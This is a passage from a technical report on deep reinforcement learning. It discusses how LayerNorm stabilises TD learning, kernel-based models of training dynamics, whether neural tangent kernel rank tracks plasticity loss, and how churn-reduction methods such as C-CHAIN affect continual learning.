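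In the offline tests, LayerNorm kept SEEM low and values stable. Weight normalisation helped somewhat, while weight decay and dropout made little difference at the strengths tested. With batch normalisation, which uses statistics from the whole batch, SEEM started low but later rose, and the values swung widely.

LayerNorm helped most when data were scarce. With 1% of the usual transitions, it raised the total score of CQL, an established method, from 50 to 300 over nine tasks. With the full datasets, it made little difference. Adding LayerNorm to another method, Diffusion-QL, raised the average score on six maze tasks from 29.6 to 80.8. Yue and colleagues scored both versions by their final checkpoints rather than their best ones.

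*Active Advantage-Aligned Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) gives another account of LayerNorm. It explains that LayerNorm keeps Q-values within a range set by the size of the weights, even for actions outside the dataset. This prevents unlimited extrapolation at the current weights, but the range widens if the weights grow, so the bound alone does not guarantee stable training.

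Gallici and colleagues prove that TD learning can converge without a target network or replay buffer, even off-policy, if the critic combines LayerNorm with $\ell_2$ regularisation. The proof assumes bounded weights and step sizes that decay to zero. Its criterion is that the derivative of the average TD update is negative definite, which implies that small steps bring the parameters closer to a solution, meaning a point where the average update is zero. The values at such a point can still be inaccurate. The criterion is stricter than requiring stable eigenvalues, and kernel B converges without meeting it.

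In a linear critic, $\ell_2$ regularisation of strength $c$ adds $c$ to every eigenvalue that governs the parameters, so kernel A becomes stable once $c$ exceeds 0.581. With non-zero rewards, regularisation that strong would also pull the learned values well away from the correct ones. LayerNorm is useful partly because it reduces how much regularisation a critic needs.

Their algorithm, PQN, replaces the replay buffer with many copies of the environment running in parallel. It converged on Baird's counterexample, a small problem designed to make off-policy TD learning diverge. Versions without regularisation failed to converge. On Atari games, its performance was competitive with that of Rainbow, a much more complex descendant of DQN, and it ran up to 50 times faster than DQN.

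Stability does not always bring better performance. *CrossQ* (2019) found that LayerNorm allowed stable training without target networks, but with lower average scores than the versions that kept them. In Bu and colleagues' experiment, the guard stopped 17 of 32 Walker2d runs without LayerNorm and none of the 32 with it. But among the 15 pairs in which the guard stopped neither run, the median return was 85 with LayerNorm and 252 without. In Yue and colleagues' small online test on Hopper and Walker, however, SAC with LayerNorm and no moving-average target did as well as ordinary SAC, while SAC with neither scored close to zero.

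### Changing batches in very wide networks

The eigenvalues of $M$ describe an average over fixed data, whereas a real agent trains on one batch after another. In the infinite-width limit the kernel stays constant across batches, so we can calculate exactly how the values change while the targets are frozen. *When Data Geometry Meets Deep Function* (2022) treated offline policy evaluation with frozen targets as kernel regression. St-Arnaud and colleagues extend this to changing batches and to training that stops before the network fits each one.

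Let $X$ be the current batch, $K$ its kernel matrix and $y$ its frozen targets. If training on the batch began at time $s$, then at time $t$ the value of any pair $x$ is

$$Q_t(x)=Q_s(x)-k(x,X)\,K^{-1}\big(I-e^{-(t-s)K}\big)\big(Q_s(X)-y\big).$$

The middle factor gives the share of each error pattern that the network has learned so far, and $k(x,X)K^{-1}$ extends the correction to $x$. Each batch starts from the values left by the previous one, so the values at any time are a sum with one term per batch. Computing them takes time proportional to the square of the number of batches.

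Besides the assumptions given earlier, such as a deterministic environment, the derivation requires the kernel matrix to be invertible for every batch. It guarantees progress only on the current batch. Fitting that batch can disturb the values of pairs in others, and the formula does not ensure that errors shrink from one target refresh to the next. Lyle and others (2022) solved the case in which predictions and targets move together.

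St-Arnaud and colleagues used the formula in place of a trained Q-network in DoorKey, a MiniGrid task in which the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They added rewards of 0.2 for the key and 0.4 for the door, plus small rewards for moving closer to the next objective. The training loss jumped whenever new data arrived, then quickly fell back to near zero. To keep training stable, they held the buffer fixed between rounds of data collection, shortened the training time per batch over each round, and restarted this schedule when new data arrived. The test shows that the formula can fit changing data and periodically updated targets, but not how closely a finite network follows the formula.

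They also used an optimisation solver to search the grid for state-action pairs where the formula gives extreme values, and added these pairs to the replay buffer. In an $8\times8$ grid with 1,000 learning steps, this raised the average score of DQN from 0 to 0.10, and that of a variant with softer action choices from 0.74 to 1.02. The second gain is only slightly larger than the standard deviation of either score. The method also requires explicit constraints that describe every valid state, which is possible for a small grid but not for most tasks.

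### Policy gradients

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. They raise the log-probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lower it for the others. Let $a$ be the vector of advantages, which measure how much better or worse each action was. For a batch of sampled actions, one step of plain gradient ascent changes their log-probabilities by

$$\Delta\log\pi\approx\eta\,K a,$$

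where $K$ is now the kernel of the log-probabilities. Its off-diagonal entries and null directions have the same meaning as for a critic.

The stability calculation does not carry over directly to policy-gradient methods. With accurate advantages and fresh data, a policy-gradient step follows the gradient of the expected return, so a small enough step improves the return and the runaway targets of TD learning do not arise. But training does not shrink a fixed vector of errors at rates set by the eigenvalues, because each step changes how often the agent takes each action and which states it reaches, and so changes both the advantages and the inputs to the kernel. Reusing old data weakens the guarantee of improvement, because the batch then reflects an earlier policy. Many of these methods also train a critic by bootstrapping to estimate the advantages, and the matrix $M$ still applies to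 that critic.

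## Test whether kernel rank tracks the ability to learn

Many researchers treat a falling kernel rank as a sign that a network is losing plasticity, the ability to learn new targets or data. Testing this requires measuring kernel rank and learning ability separately across many networks and comparing the two.

### The claim

In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) say that a network has lost plasticity if it cannot optimise its objective as effectively as a randomly initialised network. They find several independent causes. Units can die, outputting a constant and passing no gradient back. Units can also become linear, as a ReLU does when its input is always positive, and too many linear units make the network less expressive. Growing weights make the loss landscape sharper. Lyle and colleagues argue that these causes produce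 similar degeneracies in the empirical kernel, which predict difficulties in training.

*Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reason for expecting kernel rank to track the ability to learn. When kernel rank is low, small steps can produce only a few output patterns, and the network cannot fit new targets that lie outside them.

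An experiment from the 2024 paper shows how this can happen. Lyle and colleagues trained networks on MNIST images with random targets plus a constant offset, then fine-tuned them on new random targets. Networks trained with larger offsets learned the new targets less well, even though the first task never changed during training. These networks had stored the offset in one direction of feature space, which was much larger than the others, and the kernel showed a similar pattern. Critics in reinforcement learning have the same problem, because their value estimates tend to move away from zero as the policy improves.

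Suppose 100 inputs have perpendicular gradients of length 1, and training adds the same extra component, with squared length 10, to all of them. The kernel matrix goes from 100 eigenvalues of 1 to one eigenvalue of 1,001 and 99 eigenvalues of 1, and its effective rank falls from 100 to about 2. At a learning rate of $1/\lambda_{\max}$, an error that averages zero over the inputs now takes about 4,600 steps to shrink to 1% of its original size, instead of one. The exact rank is still 100, so in this case only the effective rank reflects the slowdown.

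Such examples are not enough to support the claim, because a low kernel rank could have harmless causes even if every cause of lost plasticity also lowered the rank. The earlier ten-class classifier, for example, had a low effective rank but learned its labels within eight steps. Lost plasticity may also be temporary. Lyle and colleagues point out that a network can enter a region where learning is slow and later leave it.

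### Feature rank in Q-learning

The debate began with feature rank. In *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) measured it as the smallest number of singular values that add up to 99% of the sum of all the singular values. In offline Q-learning on Atari games, the rank often ended between 20 and 100, although the last hidden layer had 512 units. Performance generally deteriorated as the rank fell, and they call low rank "strongly associated" with poor performance. Taking more gradient steps per environment step lowered both rank and scores further.

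Several controls linked the rank collapse to bootstrapping. Using a dataset four times as large did not prevent it, nor did reinitialising the network before each round of fitting, but training the network on observed returns instead of bootstrapped targets did prevent it. In a small gridworld where the correct values could be computed, a linear function of the learned features fit those values less accurately as the rank fell, so the features had become less useful for the task.

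Kumar and colleagues explain the collapse partly with a kernel model. They treat each round of Q-learning as regularised regression with a fixed kernel matrix $G$. After $k$ rounds from zero, the values are

$$Q=A\,(I+S+\dots+S^{k-1})\,R,\qquad A=G(cI+G)^{-1},\quad S=\gamma PA,$$

where $R$ holds the rewards, $P$ the transition probabilities and $c$ the strength of the regularisation. Under a technical condition on $S$, they prove that the singular values of the sum in brackets generally become more unequal over the rounds. For example, if $S$ has eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.1, the two singular values start at 1 and approach 10 and 1.11. The effective rank of the sum falls, but its exact rank remains 2. The kernel itself never changes in this model, so the proof does not predict a fall in kernel rank.

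*An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (Gulcehre et al., 2022) tested the link between feature rank and performance on three groups of offline tasks. It found a direct association only in restricted settings, and the association disappeared when the hyperparameters varied more widely. It also concluded that bootstrapping alone does not explain the collapse in rank. The earlier association may have arisen because extra gradient steps lower both rank and performance, without one causing the other.

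In 2023, Lyle and colleagues measured plasticity directly. They trained 128 DQN agents on small decision problems built from MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. In some, the agent earned a reward by naming the image's class, and in others the labels were random or the reward was rare. Every 5,000 steps they paused the run, trained a copy of the network for 2,000 steps on random targets and recorded the final loss. They did this for ten sets of targets before resuming the run.

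Feature rank correlated positively with plasticity under some reward structures and negatively under others. The correlations for weight norm, weight rank and the number of inactive units also changed sign between settings, and all were weak. Lyle and colleagues conclude that none of these quantities is a robust cause of plasticity loss. Feature rank could still matter, because a cause can have opposite effects in different circumstances, but we cannot use it to judge plasticity without knowing the task. The experiment did not include kernel rank, which can be high even when feature rank is low.

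### Curvature at the start of a new task

Lyle and colleagues propose the curvature of the loss as a better explanation. When they retrained copies from later checkpoints, the loss fell more slowly and erratically, but it did not level off early at a high value. This suggests that the networks had become hard to optimise rather than stuck in poor local minima.

To see whether gradient descent or mere movement away from the initial weights causes this, they compared training with a random walk whose steps had the same length. The largest Hessian eigenvalues grew much faster under gradient descent, and gradients for different inputs began to conflict. They computed this Hessian for a squared loss whose targets were the network's current outputs plus random noise. For a summed loss, the Hessian averaged over the noise is $2J^\top J$, which has the same non-zero eigenvalues as $2K$. The kernel's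 largest eigenvalues therefore grew too, which increases the spread but need not reduce the exact rank.

Prakash and colleagues make the stronger claim that a collapse of the Hessian spectrum drives plasticity loss. Their theory uses the budget-based cut-off described earlier, under which a pattern is slow if more than a fraction $\gamma$ of its error remains after the allotted steps. Successful training then requires

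$$\gamma\,\|e_{\text{slow}}\|\le\tau,$$

where $e_{\text{slow}}$ is the part of the initial error in slow patterns and $\tau$ is the largest acceptable final error. For example, suppose that an error of length 10 has to shrink to 1, and $\gamma=0.5$. The slow part can then have a length of at most 2, or 4% of the squared error.

This condition depends on the errors as well as the eigenvalues. Prakash and colleagues argue that it becomes statistically impossible to meet as the number of fast patterns falls. Their argument holds if new errors are spread randomly over the patterns, but in a structured task, most of the error can lie in a few fast patterns.

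Their test in a simplified network shows that kernel rank does not always track plasticity. They trained a ReLU network 1,000 units wide on a series of Permuted MNIST tasks, each of which applies a new shuffle to the pixels of the digit images. They trained only the first-layer weights, and kept fixed both the output weights and which units each input activates. Training accuracy fell over the tasks, as did the number of large eigenvalues of $C^{1/2}KC^{1/2}$, the kernel weighted by the loss's second derivatives.

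But in this network $K$ does not depend on the trained weights. Prakash and colleagues also prove that shuffling the pixels leaves the infinite-width kernel unchanged. So $K$ must have stayed the same, apart from small random differences between tasks, while the network got worse at learning. The change came from $C$, which shrinks as predictions become confident. A network that starts a new task with confident wrong predictions has to change its outputs a lot, whatever its kernel's rank.

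In ordinary networks trained on Continual ImageNet, where every task is to distinguish a new pair of classes, the Hessian had a broad spectrum at the start of task 100 but only a few isolated non-zero eigenvalues by the start of task 1,400. Test accuracy was higher when more of the eigenvalues exceeded 0.03. These measurements were taken before training on each task, so they show that the collapse came before the failure to learn.

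Prakash and colleagues also tried to prevent the collapse in four settings, including a simulated walking robot whose ground friction keeps changing. A penalty that combined $\ell_2$ regularisation with raising the effective feature rank preserved plasticity in all four, whereas raising the rank alone did so in none. They describe their causal claim as empirical and leave a theory for reinforcement learning to future work.

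### Kernel rank when reinforcement learning tasks change

Nisioti and colleagues tracked kernel rank itself in ten reinforcement learning settings. Each run had 20 tasks, and the agents were not told when the task changed. Some changes added a fixed offset to the observations and others reversed the order of the actions. In MiniGrid, the agent alternated between an $8\times8$ and a $16\times16$ room.

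They compared PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, with variants designed for changing tasks. ReDo-PPO periodically reinitialises nearly inactive units, TRAC-PPO pulls the weights towards their initial values, and C-CHAIN reduces churn. Another variant trains a population of PPO agents. They also tested two kinds of neuroevolution, which searches for good weights by changing them at random and comparing the returns. A genetic algorithm keeps the best networks and mutates them, while evolution strategies move a single set of weights towards the changes that worked best.

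Nisioti and colleagues computed the effective rank of the policy's kernel on 128 states from the current task. For discrete actions, they first subtracted the mean logit so that the kernel excluded logit changes that do not affect behaviour.

PPO and ReDo-PPO lost kernel rank on MiniGrid. ReDo-PPO also lost rank on two classic control tasks, CartPole and Acrobot, when the actions were reversed. Neither kind of neuroevolution lost rank in any setting. Nisioti and colleagues suggest that such symptoms come from gradient-based optimisation and not from changing tasks alone.

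The mechanism that aligns a kernel with its targets may explain this result. Backpropagation repeatedly moves the weights along the output gradients of the training inputs, which can strengthen a few shared directions. Random mutations don't tend to do this. The experiment doesn't isolate this difference, because the methods also differ in their objectives and in how they use data, and the network reported for neuroevolution is an average over a population.

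Kernel rank tracked learning poorly in several of these settings. On CartPole with reversed actions, ReDo-PPO lost rank, yet the gradient-based methods relearned the task after every switch. On MountainCar with reversed actions, PPO, C-CHAIN and the PPO population learned only one of the two action orders, although Nisioti and colleagues report no loss of rank for these methods. Evolution strategies failed in the same way on both Acrobot and MountainCar because nearly all the mutated networks earned the same return after a switch. This left selection without a learning signal, which the kernel does not measure.

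The genetic algorithm's weights grew by a factor of ten to a hundred in the classic control tasks, which made the action probabilities nearly 0 or 1. The policy gradient almost vanishes at that point, but mutations can still change which action the agent prefers. The logit kernel leaves out the step that converts logits into probabilities, so its rank can stay high when a gradient method would barely learn.

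The choice of states also changed the result. On MiniGrid, the kernel rank of every method rose and fell as the room size changed. The agent sees only a $7\times7$ patch around itself, and a random walk in the larger room visits fewer distinct views. Someone who compared one checkpoint from each room could mistake the difference in rank for a change in plasticity. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, rank depended mostly on the observation offset, because large offsets saturated the hidden units.

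All of these measurements are of policy networks. The PPO agents also had separate critics, but Nisioti and colleagues do not report the critics' kernel ranks. The study therefore does not show whether bootstrapping lowers the rank of a critic's kernel.

### A network with high rank that cannot learn

Wang and colleagues prove that a network can have almost full kernel rank and still learn nothing. They take $n$ inputs, each a vector with a single 1 in its own position, and the network

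$$f(x)=v\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx),$$

with at least $n$ hidden units and all the output weights $v$ equal to zero. They choose $W$ so that each of the first $n-2$ inputs activates one hidden unit of its own with strength $\tfrac12$, while the last two inputs activate no units. The kernel matrix then has $n-2$ eigenvalues of $\tfrac14$ and two eigenvalues of 0.

The target is $+1$ for one of the last two inputs, $-1$ for the other and 0 for the rest. The network predicts 0 everywhere, so it already fits the first $n-2$ targets and those inputs contribute no gradient. The last two predictions are wrong, but every hidden unit is off for those inputs, so they contribute no gradient either. Training therefore never changes any parameter, whatever the learning rate, batch size or number of steps. With $n=100$, both the effective rank and the energy rank of the kernel are 98.

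For comparison, Wang and colleagues prove that one full-batch step can remove almost all of the loss on the same task for a very wide network with random hidden weights and zero output weights. As the width grows, this network's kernel matrix approaches a multiple of $I + J$, where $I$ is the identity and $J$ is the all-ones matrix. For $n=100$, the largest eigenvalue of this limit is 101 times each of the other 99, which gives an effective rank of about 19 and an energy rank of 1. The network that learns therefore has a much lower rank than the one that does not.

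The single-step result overstates how quickly the random network learns. The step uses a learning rate about fifty times the stability limit, which works only because the targets average zero and so have no component along the largest eigenvector. At a learning rate of $1/\lambda_{\max}$ with a constant kernel, the random network would still learn, taking about 460 steps to reduce the error to 1%, whereas the high-rank network never learns.

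A second construction covers classification into two classes of equal size. The kernel has $n-1$ positive eigenvalues, and its only null direction is the pattern that separates the classes. Full-batch gradient descent makes no progress because the examples' gradients, though non-zero this time, cancel when averaged. The proof therefore does not rule out learning from mini-batches.

### What the counterexample rules out

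The earlier bound on the gradient implies that if a network's kernel has strictly full rank on its training inputs, a network trained with squared loss cannot be at a stationary point while errors remain. Wang and colleagues' regression example depends on the two missing directions, which contain the entire target.

The example shows that a high kernel rank does not guarantee that a network can learn its targets. The kernel can still be informative when read together with those targets. Here, projecting the initial errors onto the eigenvectors would show that 100% of the squared error lies in null directions, which is enough to predict that the next step will fail.

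Strictly full rank guarantees very little about training speed, however, and a tiny eigenvalue may not slow training for long. If each of the last two inputs in the regression example instead activates its own hidden unit with strength 0.001, the kernel has full rank, but two of its eigenvalues are $10^{-6}$. At a learning rate of 0.1, the errors would take 46 million steps to shrink to 1% if the kernel stayed constant. In the actual network they take about 100, because the hidden and output weights amplify each other and the kernel grows.

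The effective rank barely differs between the permanently stuck network and the one that learns in 100 steps. The exact rank distinguishes them if the calculation is precise enough to separate $10^{-6}$ from zero. A cut-off based on the training budget would wrongly classify the second network as stuck, because it relies on the kernel staying constant.

### Ranking checkpoints by how well they learn

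Wang and colleagues also tested whether kernel rank predicts which of two checkpoints will learn a task faster. They measured learning as the share of the initial loss that $k$ steps of SGD remove. The baseline is 50%, the expected accuracy of random guessing.

As an alternative to rank, they propose optimisation readiness, which uses gradients of the loss on the new task. It is the product of two ratios:

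$$\frac{\|\nabla_\theta\mathcal L\|^2}{\mathcal L}\times\frac{\|\nabla_\theta\mathcal L\|^2}{\mathbb E\,\|\hat g\|^2}.$$

The left ratio measures how strong the gradient is relative to the loss. The right ratio compares the full gradient with the mini-batch gradients $\hat g$ and is lower when the mini-batch gradients are noisy. Wang and colleagues prove that, if the loss is smooth, a higher product of the two ratios guarantees a larger improvement from one sufficiently small step.

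Their regression task has binary inputs, some of which change slowly over time. They trained 20 networks on 1,000 tasks in succession, saved 201 checkpoints per run and tested the checkpoints on 30 new tasks. For classification they used Permuted MNIST, with 20 runs and 10 test tasks. The table shows the share of checkpoint pairs that each measure ordered correctly.

| Measure | Regression, 1 step | Regression, 100 steps | Permuted MNIST, 1 step | Permuted MNIST, 100 steps |
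|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation readiness | 98.7% | 97.7% | 90.6% | 89.9% |
| Kernel energy rank | 76.5% | 77.9% | not reported | not reported |
| Hessian energy rank | 73.4% | 74.6% | 82.1% | 71.7% |
| Effective feature rank | 69.8% | 70.4% | 85.8% | 87.3% |
| Share of active units | 67.1% | 67.9% | 34.6% | 39.1% |

On the regression task, kernel rank was correct about 77% of the time, compared with about 98% for optimisation readiness. It still did better than feature rank, Hessian rank and the share of active units, so it was informative about learning.

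The test's design partly explains the large gap. For one small SGD step, the share of the loss removed is approximately the learning rate times the gradient-strength ratio, so optimisation readiness should predict it almost perfectly. Even 100 steps at the test's learning rate of 0.001 is a short training run, whereas plasticity usually refers to how well a network can learn a whole task. The scoring also counts ties as errors. Energy rank is a whole number and can take only a few values in a small network, so ties may have lowered its score. Wang and colleagues do not report the kernel's effective rank, which would have avoided most ties.

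The evidence is also narrow. The regression networks had only two hidden layers of five units each. The paper reports no kernel result for Permuted MNIST, where the networks were larger and feature rank came within a few percentage points of optimisation readiness. All the tasks were supervised, so there is no comparable ranking test for a critic that learns from its own predictions.

Optimisation readiness is closer to a kernel measure than it looks. With half the squared error averaged over $n$ inputs, and the error written as $\sum_i c_iv_i$ in the kernel's eigenvectors, the gradient-strength ratio equals

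$$\frac{2}{n}\,\frac{\sum_i\lambda_i c_i^2}{\sum_i c_i^2}.$$

This is an average of the eigenvalues, weighted by how much of the error lies along each eigenvector. The ranking test therefore shows that the eigenvalues predict learning much better when combined with the errors, not that kernels are uninformative.

### Why random targets favour rank

Many tests of plasticity use random targets, and rank tracks learning much more closely in these tests. To create these targets, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, add an independent random offset to the network's current prediction on each input. They then measure the share of the initial loss that a fixed number of training steps removes.

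Such errors are spread evenly over the eigenvectors on average. With a constant kernel and plain gradient descent on $n$ inputs, the expected share of the loss removed after $T$ steps is

$$1-\frac1n\sum_i(1-\eta\lambda_i)^{2T}.$$

Each fast pattern adds almost 1 to the count of what the network can learn, and each very slow one adds almost 0, so the fraction of the loss removed is close to the number of large eigenvalues divided by $n$. For example, with eigenvalues of 10, 1 and 0.01, a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 steps, the network removes 73% of the loss, which is close to the 67% of patterns that are fast (two of the three).

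The theory therefore predicts a strong correlation between a budget-based rank and this kind of plasticity. Such a correlation is little evidence about tasks with structured targets, because random targets test the ability to adjust every prediction separately, while a new reward function may require only a few broad changes in value.

### A test protocol

The following procedure tests whether kernel rank indicates plasticity in a particular agent. It requires several independent runs, because rank and plasticity can both drift over a single run even if they are unrelated.

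1. Save the network, target network and optimiser state at regular intervals. In the 2023 experiments, outdated Adam statistics after a sudden change of task caused updates so large that most ReLU units stopped responding. A test that starts Adam afresh would miss this problem.

2. Choose a fixed set of probe inputs from early, middle and late training, and use it for every checkpoint. Also compute the kernel on recent data, and keep different tasks or room sizes separate. Report the exact rank, the effective rank and the largest and smallest eigenvalues, with the same numerical precision and cut-off throughout.

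3. Run the same calculations on several freshly initialised networks. Nisioti and colleagues found that 49% of the hidden units in untrained MountainCar policies were nearly inactive on their reversed-action probe states. Without that baseline, a similar figure late in training would look like damage. Do not assume that the fresh network is the best possible starting point, however. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the ability to learn rose early in training before it declined.

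4. Measure how the errors on the next task line up with the kernel. For a critic, compute the TD errors just after a target update, then the share of their squared length in patterns too slow for the training budget. The weighted average of the eigenvalues given above is a useful single number. If the agent uses Adam, replace $K$ with $JDJ^\top$.

5. Retrain copies of every checkpoint and of the fresh networks. Use both random offsets and the agent's real next targets, held fixed during the test. The budget of 2,000 steps and ten sets of random targets from the 2023 paper is a reasonable start. Adding the offsets to each network's current predictions, as Bordne and Biedenkapp do, gives all checkpoints about the same initial loss. Record the whole learning curve, since slow progress and an early plateau call for different explanations.

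6. Repeat the retraining at a few learning rates. A checkpoint that diverges at the agent's usual rate but learns well at a lower one has a step-size problem, even if its rank has fallen.

7. Compare networks from different runs at the same point in training. Check how often the one with the higher kernel rank learns better, give ties half credit, and do the same for the measure that includes the errors. Kernel rank is useful on its own only if it predicts retraining better than the age of the checkpoint does.

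A checkpoint may pass the retraining test even though the agent is failing. The test's fixed targets remove the feedback between predictions and targets, so the next check is whether TD learning is stable. Bordne and Biedenkapp trained SAC agents on three simulated control tasks with noisy observations or actions. In the hardest settings, agents failed mainly because their value estimates diverged, rather than because they gradually lost plasticity. If the value estimates are stable, the agent may not be reaching the states or rewards it needs to learn from.

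## See what happens when methods change the kernel

Comparing checkpoints can show that kernel rank and learning ability fall together, but not that one causes the other. A better test is to change the kernel and see whether learning improves. Several recent methods do this in continual reinforcement learning, where an agent faces a series of tasks, and most of them improve learning. But they also change other things, such as the length of the gradients, so the improvement alone does not show that the change in rank caused it.

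### Churn in kernel terms

A training step on one batch also changes the outputs on inputs outside it, and this change is churn. If a batch $B$ has $b$ inputs and the loss is an average over them, the update formula for an input $\bar x$ outside the batch becomes

$$C(\bar x)=f(\bar x;\theta+\Delta\theta)-f(\bar x;\theta)\approx-\frac{\eta}{b}\sum_{i\in B}k(\bar x,x_i)\,g_i.$$

In the toy model at the start of this report, a step on $x_1$ also lowered the prediction on $x_2$ by 0.1, which is churn if the batch contains only $x_1$.

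Churn can be useful, because a network without it would generalise no better than a lookup table. For deep linear networks, *Novelty geometry, plasticity locus, and interference in hierarchical neural networks* (2026) shows that the same kernel determines how fast a network learns an item and how much learning that item disturbs older items and helps with related ones.

Churn and rank are also different quantities. Compare the kernel matrices

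$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\0.5&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The left matrix has rank 1 and produces no churn, because the second input's gradient is zero. The right matrix has rank 2, but a step on either input changes the other input's output half as much as its own. Doubling a kernel doubles the churn without changing the rank. Churn grows as rank falls when the gradients keep their length but increasingly point the same way.

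Low rank is desirable in some parts of the kernel matrix. *KAN-CL* (2026) studies forgetting in Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, which learn their nonlinearities as splines (curves made of short pieces). It bounds the rank of the kernel block that links two tasks. If on average half of the spline pieces serve only one task, this block has at most half the rank it would have in an ordinary network. When the block is zero, training on the second task does not change the outputs on the first task, to first order. The full matrix over both tasks can still have full rank.

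### The proposed cycle between rank and churn

Tang and Berseth had already proposed churn reduction for single tasks in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024). They describe a chain effect, in which churn in the value estimates and churn in the policy compound each other and bias later updates.

In 2025, Tang and colleagues extended the idea to continual learning and connected it to kernel rank. In their account, the first task's data and targets have a simple structure, and gradient descent tends to find simple functions that treat many inputs alike. The gradients therefore become correlated, which lowers the kernel's rank and increases churn. By the time the task changes, this churn has already shaped how the network responds to the new data, and the kernel on that data has a lower rank than it did in the fresh network. Churn then increases further,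 and learning becomes less stable with each task.

The kernel formula shows that correlated gradients of a given length cause churn, but not that churn lowers rank. Churn is a change in outputs, whereas rank depends on output gradients. A training step changes those gradients through the network's second derivatives, but Tang and colleagues do not derive the direction of that change. They also suggest that kernels with non-zero off-diagonal entries are usually not full-rank, but the right-hand matrix above is a counterexample.

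### C-CHAIN penalises churn

Their method, Continual Churn Approximated Reduction (C-CHAIN), adds a penalty on the squared churn over a reference batch $R$ that does not overlap with the training batch:

$$L_{\text{churn}}=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{\bar x\in R}\big[C(\bar x)^2\big].$$

With PPO, both batches come from the agent's most recent experience, so the method doesn't need a memory of old tasks or a signal that the task has changed. It applies the penalty only to the policy network and automatically adjusts the penalty's weight to keep the penalty in a fixed ratio to the PPO loss.

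To see what the penalty does, take one training input $x$ with error $e$, one reference input $\bar x$ and half the squared error as the loss. The churn is $-\eta ke$, where $k=k(\bar x,x)$, and the gradient of the penalty is

$$\eta^2e^2k\,\nabla_\theta k+\eta^2k^2e\,\nabla_\theta f(x).$$

The part with $\nabla_\theta k$ pushes the off-diagonal kernel entry towards zero, an effect Tang and colleagues call gradient decorrelation. But $k$ is the product of the two gradients' lengths and their cosine, so training can also reduce it by shortening the gradients. If both gradients halve in length, $k$ falls to a quarter while the cosine and the rank stay the same.

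The remaining part changes the size of the ordinary training step. With a single pair of inputs, it always points the same way as the ordinary loss gradient $e\,\nabla_\theta f(x)$, so it lengthens the step, most of all when the gradients overlap strongly. Tang and colleagues conclude that it can speed up or slow down learning, but their derivation reverses the sign of the squared loss's derivative. With larger batches, this part can lengthen or shorten the step.

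The C-CHAIN experiments cover 24 continual environments. Four are classic control problems in which each new task adds a different fixed offset to the observations. Sixteen are ProcGen video games, which generate levels automatically, with five levels per sequence. In three, simulated walking robots learn a sequence of movements. The last is a sequence of three MinAtar games (simplified Atari games), played by a double DQN agent instead of PPO. The scores are average returns over the whole of training, so they depend on how quickly and stably the agent learns as well as on its final performance.

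| Environment | Ordinary agent | New network for each task | Best other remedy | C-CHAIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic control, sum of 4 | −1,157 | −147 | −244 (L2 Init) | −221 |
| ProcGen, sum of 16 | 55.0 | 70.8 | 77.3 (TRAC) | 101.8 |
| Walker | 305 | 396 | not tested | 473 |
| Quadruped | 250 | 235 | not tested | 315 |
| Dog | 130 | 137 | not tested | 174 |
| MinAtar | 22.0 | not tested | not tested | 29.5 |

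C-CHAIN had a higher average than the ordinary agent in all 24 environments and came first in 14 of the 16 ProcGen games. In classic control, its lead over L2 Init, which penalises distance from the initial weights, came entirely from MountainCar. L2 Init did better on CartPole (266 against 160) and LunarLander.

C-CHAIN often beat agents that started each task with a new network. Tang and colleagues take this as a sign that PPO loses plasticity even within a single task. But starting over also discards useful skills, as they note for the robots, where learning to stand helps with learning to walk.

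C-CHAIN's advantage did not carry over to supervised learning. On MNIST images with new random labels for each task, average accuracy was 15% for the ordinary network, 25% with C-CHAIN and 86% with L2 Init. Tang and colleagues suggest that churn accumulates more in reinforcement learning and that good solutions to the MNIST tasks lie close to the initial weights.

### Rank is one of several things C-CHAIN changes

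The kernel evidence comes from one ProcGen game, Starpilot. The measured rank of the ordinary agent's kernel was unstable and fell overall, while the off-diagonal entries grew. With C-CHAIN, the rank stayed high and the off-diagonal entries stayed small. TRAC, which pulls the weights towards their starting values, was between the other two on these measures. The ordinary agent scored 8.0, TRAC 18.1 and C-CHAIN 19.7.

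They split each round of experience into 100 mini-batches, computed the gradient of the PPO loss on each, and measured the matrix of inner products between these gradients. Its entries depend on the kernel, but also on the advantages and on averaging within each mini-batch, so this matrix is not the NTK.

This makes a high rank ambiguous. Suppose the 100 mini-batch gradients share a common part with squared length $a$, and each also has its own noise with squared length $s$, perpendicular to the common part and to the other gradients' noise. The matrix then has one eigenvalue of $100a+s$ and 99 eigenvalues of $s$. Tang and colleagues measure rank as the number of largest eigenvalues needed to reach 99% of the total. If $a=0$, the gradients have nothing in common and the rank is 99. If $a=100s$, they point in nearly the same direction and the rank is 1. A low rank could therefore mean a clear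 learning signal. The ordinary agent's matrix in Starpilot looked less healthy. It had large off-diagonal entries of both signs, so many of the mini-batch gradients opposed each other along a few shared directions.

C-CHAIN also reduced the diagonal entries of this matrix, which are the squared lengths of the gradients. Tang and colleagues consider this a further benefit, since they regard growing gradients as another symptom of an unhealthy network. But because the gradients both overlapped less and were shorter, the experiments do not show which change helped the agent learn better.

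In an ablation, they split the penalty's gradient into a component along the PPO gradient and a component perpendicular to it, then trained with each alone. Each component helped in both games they tested, Starpilot and Chaser, and the perpendicular one helped more. So the penalty's benefit doesn't come only from changing the step along the PPO gradient. But the ablation doesn't isolate the effect of decorrelating gradients. The perpendicular component can also shorten them, and it can keep the policy's outputs from changing, which may help by itself.

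In these games, the penalty's weighted value was 1,000 to 100,000 times the size of the PPO loss. That ratio exaggerates the penalty's influence on the gradient, because the PPO loss often averages close to zero. But Adam divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its total gradient, so a large penalty component shrinks the part of the step that comes from the PPO loss, even when it is perpendicular to the PPO gradient.

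### Why starting from the last solution might matter

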